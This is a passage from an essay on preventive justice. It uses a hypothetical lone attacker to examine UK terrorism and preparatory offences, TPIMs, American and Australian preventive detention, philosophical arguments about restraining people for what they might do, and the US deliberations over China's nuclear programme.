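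Conspiracy applies much earlier but requires at least two people. If Owen had persuaded a friend to join him in March, both would have been guilty of conspiracy to murder as soon as they agreed, even without a weapon. In a roughly similar case in 2018, a jury convicted two teenagers from Northallerton in Yorkshire of plotting to shoot pupils and teachers at their school. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, includes them among ten cases in his *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), which the government commissioned after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024.

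Parliament passed section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 after the London bombings of July 2005. Under it, a person, even acting alone, commits an offence by doing anything to prepare for an act of terrorism, if they intend to carry out the act or help someone else to. The preparation can be as ordinary as buying a train ticket. According to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*, courts have used the law to jail dozens of people, and the police can arrest a suspect for researching a target.

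If Owen were planning his attack on behalf of Islamic State, the police could therefore arrest him in March over the written plan. Without a cause, he falls outside section 5, because British law defines terrorism partly by its purpose, which must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Hall reads this as excluding violence that is genuinely for its own sake, since the aim must be something other than the violence.

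The law therefore makes an odd distinction between undeterrable people. On Hall's reading, someone who kills to hasten the collapse of a society they think illegitimate is advancing a cause, so the police can step in early. Ignatieff's nihilist wants only destruction, so if he works alone, the most powerful preparatory offence in British law does not apply to him.

Possession often comes later in a plot than planning, but it can be easier to prove. Section 57 covers articles held for a terrorist purpose. Section 58, on information useful to terrorists, applies whatever the owner's motive, and prosecutors used it to convict the Southport attacker of possessing an al-Qaeda manual. Laws on guns and explosives do not depend on ideology either. In 2019 a jury convicted Kyle Davies, a teenager who had ordered a pistol online and drawn up a budget of more than £10,000, of a firearms offence with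 intent to endanger life. But Hall points out that, when he wrote, it was generally legal to keep weapons at home, apart from guns and certain banned weapons. He imagined the police finding a crossbow, notes for an attack and material idolising the Columbine High School killers. They could arrest the owner on suspicion of terrorism, but prosecutors could not charge him for possessing these items.

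Association offences don't require evidence of a plot. Once the home secretary bans an organisation as terrorist, belonging to it or inviting support for it becomes a crime. This makes it easier to arrest a dangerous group's members, but it can also make a very wide range of people liable to arrest. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) counts 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, against 250 the year before. Of these, 2,779 were for supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned on 5 July. The other 255 were a rise of 2 per cent on the 2024 total. Only 486 of the 3,034 arrests led to a charge. The twelvefold rise is therefore almost no guide to how many people were planning attacks.

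### What an early arrest achieves

Owen expects to die in August, so a life sentence for preparing the attack frightens him no more than one for murder. A preparatory offence would still help, because the police could lock him up in March. Hall says the principle of terrorism legislation is, where possible, to "catch, deter, or incapacitate the attacker before he has acted". With someone like Owen, the law must rely almost entirely on catching and incapacitating him.

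Suppose Owen's sister finds the notebook and calls the police, but they cannot charge him until he is about to attack. They have to watch him for about 20 weeks. If they have a 2 per cent chance of losing track of him each week, the chance of losing him at some point is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. Surveillance also takes officers away from other cases. Hall cites a figure from the counter-terrorism police of more than 800 live investigations, involving thousands of people. Arresting him in March would avoid both the risk of losing him and the need to keep officers watching him.

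It also changes the purpose of a long sentence. Even if extra years add little deterrence, as Nagin found, they keep other people safe from Owen for longer. Hall applied this reasoning to a government bill that proposed a new crime of possessing a weapon with violent intent. He thought the four-year maximum was too short for "long-term disruption" where the owner was contemplating a killing.

Preparatory offences probably deter some people too, though the case for them doesn't depend on it. A friend half-persuaded by Owen may back out for fear of prison, and a plotter who is willing to die may still be put off by the risk of failure.

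When police act early, prosecutors have weaker evidence. If police arrested Owen at the market in August, the jury would hear that he was armed, but if they arrested him in March, the main evidence would be his notebook. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he meant to carry out the plan, and a man who writes the same plan as a fantasy is innocent. Hall warns that offences of this kind give the authorities major power, because they rely on police, prosecutors and juries to judge a person's behaviour fairly and avoid terrible mistakes about what he intended.

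### Restricting people without convicting them

The British government sometimes believes that a person is dangerous but cannot prove it in court. Prosecutors cannot use intercepted phone calls as evidence, for example, and calling an informant as a witness may reveal the informant's identity. Since 2001 the government has tried three ways of dealing with suspects it cannot convict.

The shift began in December 2001, when the UK Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals without trial or time limit if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. The government held fewer than twenty men under this power, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London. To use the power, it had to suspend part of the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do in an emergency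 threatening the life of the nation.

In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one against the government. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency but found the measure disproportionate and discriminatory. Some British citizens also posed an al-Qaeda threat, yet the government was not locking them up without trial. The detainees could leave prison at any time by agreeing to leave the country, and could then plot from abroad.

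The ruling therefore did not decide that preventive detention is always wrong. The government had argued that public safety required confining these men, yet it had not confined British suspects who posed the same danger. The judges could not strike down the statute, and the remaining detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced it in March 2005.

The replacement was the *control order*, which applied to British and foreign suspects alike. The home secretary could impose a curfew and an electronic tag on anyone reasonably suspected of having been involved in terrorism, restrict their visitors and phones, or make them move to another town. The House of Lords limited these powers, ruling in 2007 that an 18-hour curfew amounted to detention and in 2009 that suspects must learn enough of the case against them to answer it. Ministers imposed control orders on 52 people, seven of whom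 absconded.

*Terrorism prevention and investigation measures*, or TPIMs, replaced control orders at the end of 2011. Suppose Owen does have a terrorist cause, but the only proof is an intercepted call. The home secretary can impose a TPIM notice if she reasonably believes he has been involved in terrorism-related activity and considers the restrictions necessary to protect the public. A High Court judge has to give permission first, except in urgent cases, and the court later reviews the decision in full. Owen may then have to live at a particular address, stay there overnight, wear a tag and give up some of his devices.

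Parliament has raised and then lowered the standard of proof for imposing a notice. In 2015 it required ministers to be satisfied of a suspect's involvement on the balance of probabilities, but it also restored their power to move suspects to another part of the country, which the 2011 Act had removed. In 2021 it returned to reasonable belief and raised the maximum length of a notice from two years to five.

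A TPIM is not a conviction, but breaching its conditions is a crime. Hall describes Ahmed Aweys, a British Islamist convicted in 2018 of distributing terrorist publications. He later received prison sentences for fraud and for failing to meet the notification requirements of that conviction. The government then put him under a TPIM, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison for breaching it. After his release, the police obtained a five-year order restricting him under a different law. Proving that someone broke a condition is much easier than proving that he was planning an attack, so a TPIM can lead to a prison sentence when the original suspicion could not.

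These measures are weaker against anyone who is undeterrable. They work partly because the person fears prison for breaking the conditions, and a tag lets the police locate him but cannot restrain him. If he has no such fear, the effectiveness of a TPIM depends on how well officers watch him and how quickly they can reach him.

The government rarely uses TPIMs. *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (Jarvis, 2026), a quarterly statement to Parliament by the security minister, reports that two were in force on 30 November 2025 and that ministers had issued no new notices in the previous three months. Given the thousands of people under investigation, TPIMs are clearly a last resort. The Home Office calls conviction one of its most effective tools for stopping terrorists.

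But the few people affected can still be subject to a mistaken decision. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, notes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that courts now only lightly question the factual basis of the government's assessments of national security risk. He thinks it is unfair to call the judges hands-off, but he questions how far ministers' basic factual assumptions should be protected from challenge. Light scrutiny matters more for a TPIM than for a trial, because a jury may never test the evidence.

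The government has also created Youth Diversion Orders for younger suspects, since it considers TPIMs poorly designed for some of them. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet*, young people made up 20 per cent of the Security Service's casework in October 2025, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Many of their offences consist of possessing or sharing terrorist material online. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released* reports that 39 of the 255 people arrested in 2025, excluding the Palestine Action cases, were 17 or younger.

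### Hall's proposed offence

None of these terrorism powers covers Owen, who is alone and has no cause. Hall rejected the idea of widening the definition of terrorism to close this gap, whether by including any violence that is extreme enough or any that is meant to terrify, because every special power attached to the definition would widen with it. People who swap violent war footage could face prosecution for encouraging terrorism, and someone who helped organise football violence might become eligible for a TPIM. Police would have to treat almost every multiple killing as possible terrorism until they knew the motive.

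He recommended a single new crime instead. Anyone who intended to kill two or more people and did anything to prepare for it would be guilty. The motive would not matter, and the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. Owen would be guilty in March if a jury were sure he meant to carry out the plan.

Hall called the gap in the law "real and not theoretical", though it is fairly narrow. He observed that lone plotters often commit some other serious offence while preparing, unless they are particularly careful. Davies did so when he ordered a pistol. Anwar Driouich, who had written online that he wanted to carry out a massacre, went to prison in 2020 for possessing an explosive substance and terrorist manuals. The new offence would matter most for plotters who leave their illegal purchases until late or never need to make any, and these may be among the hardest to stop.

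The two-victim threshold would cover a man who plans alone to kill his former wife and her sister, but not one who plans alone to kill only his former wife, although most people would call neither plan a massacre. Hall acknowledged that it is difficult to decide how many victims to require and whether to include plans to cause serious injury as well as plans to kill. He also recognised that having to prove a terrorist purpose is "some sort of safeguard" against criminalising too many people. His offence would remove that requirement, so prosecutors would have to rely entirely on evidence of an intention to kill.

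The government accepted the idea quickly but has been slow to legislate. In July 2025 Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, told the BBC that the new offence would resemble section 5 and that the law would treat planning a mass attack as seriously as terrorism. Her successor, Shabana Mahmood, addressed Parliament on 13 April 2026, the day a public inquiry published its first report on the Southport attack. In her statement, *The Southport Inquiry*, she promised to bring the legislation forward as soon as parliamentary time allowed, and said that for someone planning an attack without an ideology "there is no crime on the statute book". That is true of someone who plans alone and owns nothing illegal, but not of the Northallerton teenagers or Davies.

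A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) placed the offence in a National Security Bill, along with new powers against cyber crime and a ban on creating and sharing the most harmful violent material. The government promises safeguards so that the offence covers only people who pose a genuine risk, but the document does not specify them. Most of the bill would apply to England and Wales, and the government was still discussing Scotland and Northern Ireland.

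In its response to the Southport inquiry, the UK government repeated the promise and announced a taskforce on extreme violence without an ideological motive. At that point the offence was not yet law. The separate law on hostile states' proxies that Parliament passed in summer 2026 would not cover Owen.

The timing also depends on a new government. Andy Burnham's ministers first faced Parliament in September (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament*). The parliamentary session began in May 2026, and sessions usually last about a year. A government bill that has not completed its stages by the end of the session is lost unless MPs agree to carry it over.

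### The United States and Australia

American law allows a form of preventive detention, but only after a criminal charge. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge can hold certain defendants until trial if no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The government must prove this by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing where the defendant has a lawyer. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), two men whom prosecutors accused of leading a Mafia family argued that such detention punished them for crimes they had not committed. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. It reasoned that Congress meant the detention to protect the public, not to punish, and that the Act applied only to people charged with especially serious offences, whose right to a speedy trial limited how long they could be held.

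If American prosecutors had charged Owen with a serious federal crime of violence in May, a judge could have kept him in jail until his trial under *Salerno*. The men held in Belmarsh faced no charge, so they were not awaiting trial.

The United States also intervenes earlier with dangerous biological agents, by controlling who may have them. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained a dangerous pathogen from a commercial supplier under false pretences. Possessing it was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress tightened the rules on transfers the following year, and after the attacks of 2001 it made it a federal crime to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not need to prove a plot. The maximum sentence is ten years, or life if they prove that the person meant to use the agent as a weapon.

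A laboratory that handles the biological agents the government considers most dangerous must register, and the FBI must check everyone who will have access. Certain groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, may not have these agents. These licensing rules work like Shavell's fence around the reservoir because they reduce the number of people capable of an attack, whereas Hall's offence removes one plotter after the police have found him. But licensing would make little difference to someone planning an attack with ordinary objects.

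Since 2017, Australian courts have been able to issue *continuing detention orders*, which keep convicted terrorists in prison after they have served their sentences. The court must be satisfied, to a high degree of probability, that the offender poses an unacceptable risk of committing another serious terrorist offence and that no less restrictive measure would work. An order can last up to three years, and a court can make another when it expires. The power is narrower than the one the British government used at Belmarsh because it requires a terrorism conviction, but the extra detention is still based on a crime the prisoner might commit.

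The leading case concerns Abdul Nacer Benbrika, whom a jury convicted in 2008 of leading a terrorist organisation in Melbourne. His 15-year sentence ended in November 2020, and the Supreme Court of Victoria then ordered his detention for three more years. In 2021 Australia's highest court upheld the law allowing such orders, reasoning that protecting the public from terrorism could justify detention that was not a punishment. In 2023 the official who monitors Australia's national security laws recommended abolishing continuing detention orders and keeping community supervision. Benbrika left prison that December under a supervision order.

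## Whether people may be restrained for what they might do

Benbrika spent three extra years in prison because he might commit a crime. A principle that long guided American criminal justice would have ruled this out. *The Preventive State*, a Law & Liberty review of a book by the legal scholar Michael Corrado, explains that under this principle the government may control people who are responsible for their actions only by punishing them or threatening to, however dangerous they are.

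Following this principle could lead to deaths when the government faces someone like Owen, the imagined plotter whom no threat of punishment would stop. Corrado saw merit in both the view that detention is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem and the view that it is never right because it attacks freedom, and he tried to reconcile them.

### Self-defence and quarantine

The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, in *Preemption* (2006), pointed out that democracies already act on predictions when they deny bail to dangerous defendants, isolate people with infectious diseases and sometimes bomb a hostile country's weapons plants. He expected them to do more of this, since threats do little to deter suicide attackers, but thought nobody had worked out when it was justified. Criminal courts have Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person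 to suffer. Dershowitz wanted a similar rule for prevention, which would have to set how many avoidable attacks a society should accept to spare one harmless suspect.

One possible principle is that a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, much as an attacker gives his victim a right to self-defence. Ferzan (2011) argued for this in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*.

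Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, compares two cases. In one, a man points a gun at you and says he will kill you. In the other, you are at the bottom of a well, and your enemy pushes a heavy man down it who will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether you may destroy the falling man. He has done nothing wrong, so if you may, it is because nobody can fairly ask you to put his life before yours. The gunman, by choosing to threaten you, has given up his right to complain when you stop him, and he cannot object that he might have missed.

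Ferzan applies the gunman's case to the state. She argues that a person becomes liable to preventive interference if he intends to cause harm, or is willing to risk it without justification, and does something to further that aim. She requires an act because a power to intervene against people for their intentions alone would invite abuse.

Under this test, the state could not intervene in January, when Owen is only fascinated by earlier killings. It could intervene in March, when he writes his plan, if it could prove that he means to carry it out. Ferzan's argument does not cover everyone in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", because someone whom no threat would stop, but who has formed no plan, has not given up any rights. The argument also does not justify monitoring millions of people to find the plotters, because almost all of those monitored would have done nothing.

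Under quarantine, health officials go further and confine people merely because they are, or may be, infectious. The philosopher Gregg Caruso bases his theory of criminal justice on an analogy with quarantine. According to *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of his book, he rejects retributive punishment and holds that the right of self-defence allows society to segregate people who pose a threat.

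But infections run their course, and doctors can test for many of them. Nobody has a test for murderous intentions, so officials could always find a reason to hold a suspect a little longer. A carrier can also infect people without choosing to, while Owen will kill only if he decides to.

### The chance to change one's mind

Because Owen has that choice, he may decide against the attack. In *Time and Punishment* (1992), the philosopher Christopher New imagined a motorist who announces that he will speed on a remote road in Alaska, where the police could not catch him afterwards. New thought the police could justly fine him beforehand if they were sure enough he would do it. An attacker who expects to die is similar, because he too can be punished only beforehand. Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that respect for people means leaving them the chance to do the right thing,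 even when we feel sure they won't.

Ferzan answers that a person who presents himself as a threat cannot complain when others treat him as one. This is convincing when a gunman is about to fire. But in March, Owen still has five months in which he might lose his nerve, fall in love or get help. Giving up the right to complain does not make him any more likely to carry out the attack.

Ferzan's remedy allows for this. The state has more time and resources than a victim of attack, so it need not act as drastically. She suggests that an agency supervise the person in ways designed to prevent the particular crime. Officials would review the supervision at set times and end it once he showed that he no longer intended to commit the crime. This suits a plotter who can be talked out of his plan. But the agency might have to confine one who is prepared to lie about his intentions and die in the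 attempt, and it would have no obvious way of learning that he had changed his mind.

This reply also does not answer Smilansky's complaint about punishment. Convicting someone of a preparatory offence gives him a sentence and a criminal record, whereas supervising him implies only that someone needs to stop him for now. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Danger*, think current criminal law wrongly punishes people who have not yet performed a culpable act, and that the state should openly restrict their liberty instead.

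### Prevention disguised as punishment

In *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001), the law professor Paul Robinson similarly argued that American legislatures had introduced preventive detention under the name of punishment, through laws such as California's "three strikes" rule. Someone who gets 25 years for a third offence that deserves three years is spending the other 22 in prison because of what he might do. But because the whole term counts as punishment, no court asks in the tenth year whether he is still dangerous, or whether an electronic tag and a curfew would be enough. Robinson wanted courts to impose the deserved punishment first, and then decide openly on any further detention, with regular reviews and non-punitive conditions.

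Hall objected that a four-year maximum for possessing a weapon with violent intent was too short for "long-term disruption". That objection relies on the reasoning Robinson criticised. Someone planning a massacre may well deserve a long sentence, but if its last ten years serve only to prevent him from attacking, Robinson's question about the tenth year also applies to his case.

Carol Steiker argued in *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998) that American courts had developed detailed rules for the state when it punishes, but very few for when it acts to prevent harm. Judges mostly asked whether a measure was punishment. If they decided it was not, as the Supreme Court did with pretrial detention, the person lost the protections of a criminal trial and received fewer protections in their place.

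The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, whom Ferzan quotes, sees civil orders as a threat to the presumption of innocence because a government could easily get round the presumption by passing a law that allows such orders. Ferzan proposes requiring strong proof in civil proceedings too, and then considers how strong it should be.

A wrongful conviction punishes an innocent person and usually leaves a guilty one free. A mistaken preventive order also does serious harm, but it may leave no plotter at large, because there may have been no plot. Wrongly letting a plotter go is worse than wrongly acquitting a criminal, because the attack is still to come. Ferzan sees these as reasons for the lower American standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, but she tentatively recommends proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the state has far more resources than the suspect and frightened societies overreact.

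Ashworth and his colleague Lucia Zedner worked out fuller limits. Ashworth and Zedner (2014), in *Preventive Justice*, accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but hold that it also has a duty of justice towards those it restrains. Their main principles are roughly these:

- The state should presume that people are harmless, and should need evidence about a particular person to overturn the presumption.
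- The danger should be one of serious harm, and officials should choose the least restrictive measure that would work.
- An independent court should decide, with safeguards that match the liberty at stake, and should review the decision regularly.
- Conditions of detention should not be punitive.

Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, complains that the book mostly extends the principles of punishment to prevention. In his view, it does not examine why prevention seems so legitimate to liberal societies, and it treats liberal criminal law only as a remedy when that law may be part of the problem. He still thinks the principles are valuable. Public fear puts the most pressure on them when the possible harm is enormous.

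### A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths

Ferzan's reasoning about mistakes becomes more troubling as the danger grows. If letting the wrong person go could lead to a million deaths, the reasoning suggests that the standard of proof should fall, but not how far. A suspect with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people represents 10,000 expected deaths. By that measure, almost anything a government could do to him would be the lesser harm, including jailing him for life or torturing him.

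The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Cheney was told in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

Treating a 1 per cent chance of an attack as a certainty goes well beyond weighing expected harm. If the attack would kill a million people, officials would count a million deaths instead of 10,000. They would also have no reason to follow a lead that is 60 per cent likely to be true before one that is 1 per cent likely, though they rarely have enough investigators for both.

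Detaining the suspect saves an expected 10,000 lives only if it ends the risk he poses and creates no other. If his detention enrages his friends and adds one percentage point to the chance that one of them kills a million people, the expected number of deaths stays the same.

The estimate of the probability may be little more than a guess. An official with a vague tip can hardly tell a 1 per cent chance of an attack from a chance of one in 100,000. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths in the first case and 10 in the second.

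Without a minimum standard of evidence, the same reasoning would apply to people about whom officials know nothing. Suppose that any citizen could kill a million people, and that one in a million would. The expected number of deaths caused by a citizen picked at random is then one. If preventing one expected death is enough to justify jailing someone, the government may jail anybody, regardless of what they have done.

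If detention always required specific evidence of the person's own intention and conduct, officials could not use high stakes to justify detaining someone on slight suspicion. Sooner or later, this rule might protect someone who really would kill a million people. But officials with weaker evidence could still make enquiries, watch the suspect or keep him away from dangerous materials. High stakes can justify these measures on slight suspicion more easily than they can justify detention.

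Time limits on detention help because investigators who search the suspect's home and question his contacts will usually find that the danger is much greater or much smaller than the 1 per cent they first estimated. Two weeks of detention may give them most of the evidence that two years would, and he would be held for a fiftieth as long.

Compensation matters if many of those detained are harmless, because they would be bearing a burden for everyone else's safety, as people in quarantine do. Ferzan reports that the legal scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg would tolerate detention before trial only if it were not penal, could equally be imposed on innocent people, and brought compensation after an acquittal. Paying 100 people $1,000 a day for two weeks would cost $1.4 million. That is a small expense for a government that believes it is saving 10,000 lives, so one that refused to pay might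 not believe its own estimate.

Independent review corrects for officials' incentive to detain too many people. A minister who frees a man who then commits a massacre will be remembered for it, while one who detains 100 harmless people may never learn of the mistake. A judge has less to lose from a release. But judges do not always act independently, and Ignatieff complained in *Liberty and Armageddon* that they had deferred too much to governments in the war on terror.

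All four safeguards depend on officials having days or weeks to act. They would be much harder to keep in a world like the one Bostrom describes, where a plotter might need only a few hours to destroy a city.

### When preventive powers are themselves the danger

Anyone who counts improbable attacks as a reason for preventive powers must also count the improbable catastrophes those powers could cause. Ignatieff thought that a democracy could lose to terrorism without being conquered, by becoming a national security state on permanent alert, with constant identity checks and permanent detention camps. Suppose that sweeping powers lower the chance of an attack that kills a million people from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which prevents 10,000 expected deaths. If they also raise the chance of a tyranny that kills three million by half a percentage point, they add 15,000 expected deaths.

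These numbers are invented, but tyrannies of that kind have existed. In February 1933 a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the German parliament building. Many historians think he acted alone. Hitler's government blamed a communist conspiracy and the next day issued an emergency decree suspending constitutional rights. The police used the decree to take opponents into "protective custody" without a court hearing, and by the end of July they were holding about 27,000 people.

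China has more recently combined detention with prediction. After a series of terrorist attacks, authorities in Xinjiang built a computer system that searches data on people's movements, phones and contacts for supposed signs of extremism. According to Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them for "education and training" in camps they could not leave.

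Both cases show how useful preventive powers are to a government with bad intentions, and a democracy cannot be sure who will govern it in twenty years. They do not show that such powers turn democracies into dictatorships, because the Nazis meant to crush their opponents anyway and China was already a one-party state.

Powers also spread in democracies, usually to less serious crimes. After September 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act gave federal agents clear authority to search a home and tell the owner later. In 2013 they made more than 11,000 requests for such searches or extensions, of which 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. Congress had never limited the power to terrorism, so agents were not misusing it, but the public had heard about it mainly as a way to stop terrorists.

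In 1998 the British Parliament first used civil orders backed by criminal penalties against antisocial behaviour. It adapted the method for suspected terrorists in 2005 and for serious crime, such as drug trafficking, in 2007.

In *Security and Liberty* (2003), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that talk of "balancing" liberty against security misleadingly suggests a whole society giving up some freedom in return for more safety. In practice, most people keep their freedom and gain the safety, while a minority, such as Muslim men or foreigners, lose their freedom. If a government detains 100 people to protect a million, the million have not made a sacrifice. Waldron also asked for evidence that a given loss of liberty would make people safer, since a frightened public may want reprisals or the appearance of action. And a government strong enough to protect people better may also be more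 able to harm them.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are much more willing to accept new powers. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology is making small groups capable of catastrophic harm. They expect liberal democracies to need more surveillance, and they deny that people have a moral right to privacy that would forbid it. On their view, a stranger who knows your secrets but does nothing with them has not violated your rights.

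Universal surveillance partly avoids Waldron's objection. Cameras that watch everyone do not single out a minority, and they burden each person less than detention does. They might also produce the specific evidence that Ferzan requires before the state restrains anyone. But the burden is equal only until officials start deciding whom to question. The old inequalities can then return, as they did in Xinjiang. Persson and Savulescu could say that the wrong then lies in how officials use the information, but that reply would not protect people whose government had already collected it.

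### How a legal limit can make people safer

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that more liberty means less security. Dragu and Polborn challenge this with a mathematical model in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*. The model has an elected government, a voter, and communities whose members can help prevent attacks by discouraging violence or reporting suspects. The government chooses how harsh its measures will be, and the communities choose how much to help. Because counter-terrorism is secret, the communities cannot see the government's choice. Harsher measures reduce the risk of attack directly, but they also make the communities less willing to help.

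Let s be the harshness of the measures, i the amount of help and p the chance of an attack. Making the measures harsher raises the chance of an attack when

∂p/∂s + (∂p/∂i)(di/ds) > 0

The first term is negative because harsher measures directly reduce the risk. The second is positive because harsher measures also reduce help, which raises the risk. The measures increase the risk overall when the second effect is larger.

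Suppose the chance of an attack would be 40 per cent if nobody did anything. Each unit of harshness, s, lowers it by one percentage point. Community help lowers it by a further 20 − 0.1s² points, so help does less as harshness rises. The government gains 10 units of benefit from each point that harshness removes, and its own costs are s²/2, so each extra unit of harshness costs it about s. Left to itself, it chooses s = 10. If frightened voters raise the benefit to 12 units per point, it chooses s = 12.

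| | Harshness | Points removed by measures | Points removed by community help | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 17.5% |
| Government free to choose | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Free to choose, frightened voters | 12 | 12 | 5.6 | 22.4% |

The government would be better off at 5 than at 10, with fewer attacks and lower costs, but it cannot get there by promising restraint. The communities expect that once they are helping, it will secretly go back to 10 to remove another five points, so they hold back. A law the government cannot evade makes the restraint believable.

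Voters can put strong pressure on governments. Dragu and Polborn cite a study of more than 800 elections in which attacks that killed at least one person made a change of government about 20 per cent more likely. They also note that reputation is a poor substitute for law, because politicians care most about the next election and secrecy hides broken promises for years.

Their general result is weaker than the one in the table. A limit somewhat below what the government would choose always increases the net benefit of prevention, but it may raise or lower the chance of an attack. If harsh measures had hardly affected the communities in the example, a limit of 5 would have made an attack more likely. The model does not show how tight a real limit should be. It also does not guarantee that the limit would hold, since a government under pressure has reason to weaken it.

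The result therefore depends on whether harsh measures drive away people who would otherwise help the police. Dragu and Polborn cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain, which found that willingness to cooperate depended mainly on whether people believed counter-terrorism was legitimate. People who say they would cooperate may not call the police, but the surveys are evidence that the effect exists.

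The community around a lone plotter may be a single relative. Owen's sister, who finds his notebook, might call the police if she expects a hearing and an attempt to help him, but she might burn it if she expects them to lock him up indefinitely over a few pages. Police would need her less if they recorded everyone all the time. Better surveillance therefore weakens Dragu and Polborn's reason for legal limits, but it also increases the danger from a government that misuses it.

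## Whether states called irrational could be deterred

When the authorities detain a plotter because they think no threat would stop him, nobody learns whether he would have carried out his plan. Governments have also judged some countries' rulers too reckless or fanatical to deter. In several cases they did not attack, so we can compare their prediction with what the country did next.

### China and "the madness of Mao"

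In November 1957 China's leader, Mao Zedong, told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that an atomic war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half (Mao Zedong, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). He said that in that case "the other half will still remain", imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century. He also said that China did not want such a war, and that the communist countries should use all means to secure fifteen years of peace.

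American officials feared that the threat of nuclear war might not deter China. In February 1963, according to the press report *Communist Unity 'Fractured'*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union had "a great deal to lose in a nuclear war" and contrasted it with China, which he considered poorer and far more belligerent. In Becker's terms, he thought that s, the severity of any punishment, was too low to deter China. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote of the "madness of Mao Tse-tung". President Kennedy never called Mao insane in public, but he privately feared that a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

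Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy administration considered doing about China's nuclear program. In April 1963 the military chiefs listed options that included propaganda, blockade, sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon, though they thought open force was unrealistic without Soviet help. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his diary that an "accidental drop" was discussed at a White House meeting that June. In July Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. He predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because whoever lacked it "shouted the loudest". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's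 ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites, but the two governments agreed to study the idea.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was much less alarmed that October. He thought China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its mainland was under serious attack, because the United States could strike China while China could not strike back at American territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his advice that "present policies require no change".

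In April 1964 Johnson completed a study of the military options. He estimated that a raid would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years, might miss some sites, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan. He was right to worry about missing sites. American analysts expected the material for the first bomb to come from a plant at Baotou, but it came from one at Lanzhou that they believed was behind schedule.

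China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has not used one since. Burr and Richelson judge that the officials who expected China to be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy, and that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

But China still used force after it got the bomb. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, although the Soviet arsenal was vastly larger. According to the research organisation CNA, Mao meant to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and hinted at a nuclear strike. China ignored the hints until August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that the Soviets had been asking other governments how they would react to an attack. Beijing then agreed to negotiate. By October China's leaders feared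 that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left the capital and put their nuclear forces on full alert.

Mao took a serious risk, then gave way to a threat once he believed it. Johnson's study had allowed for similar behavior, predicting military probes and fairly small border wars. The episode also came closer to disaster than either side intended, a danger that remains even when both sides can be deterred.

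### Iraq

After September 2001, American officials argued that Saddam Hussein was too dangerous to contain. He had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 and had used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds. The Bush administration proposed removing him before he could build a nuclear weapon.

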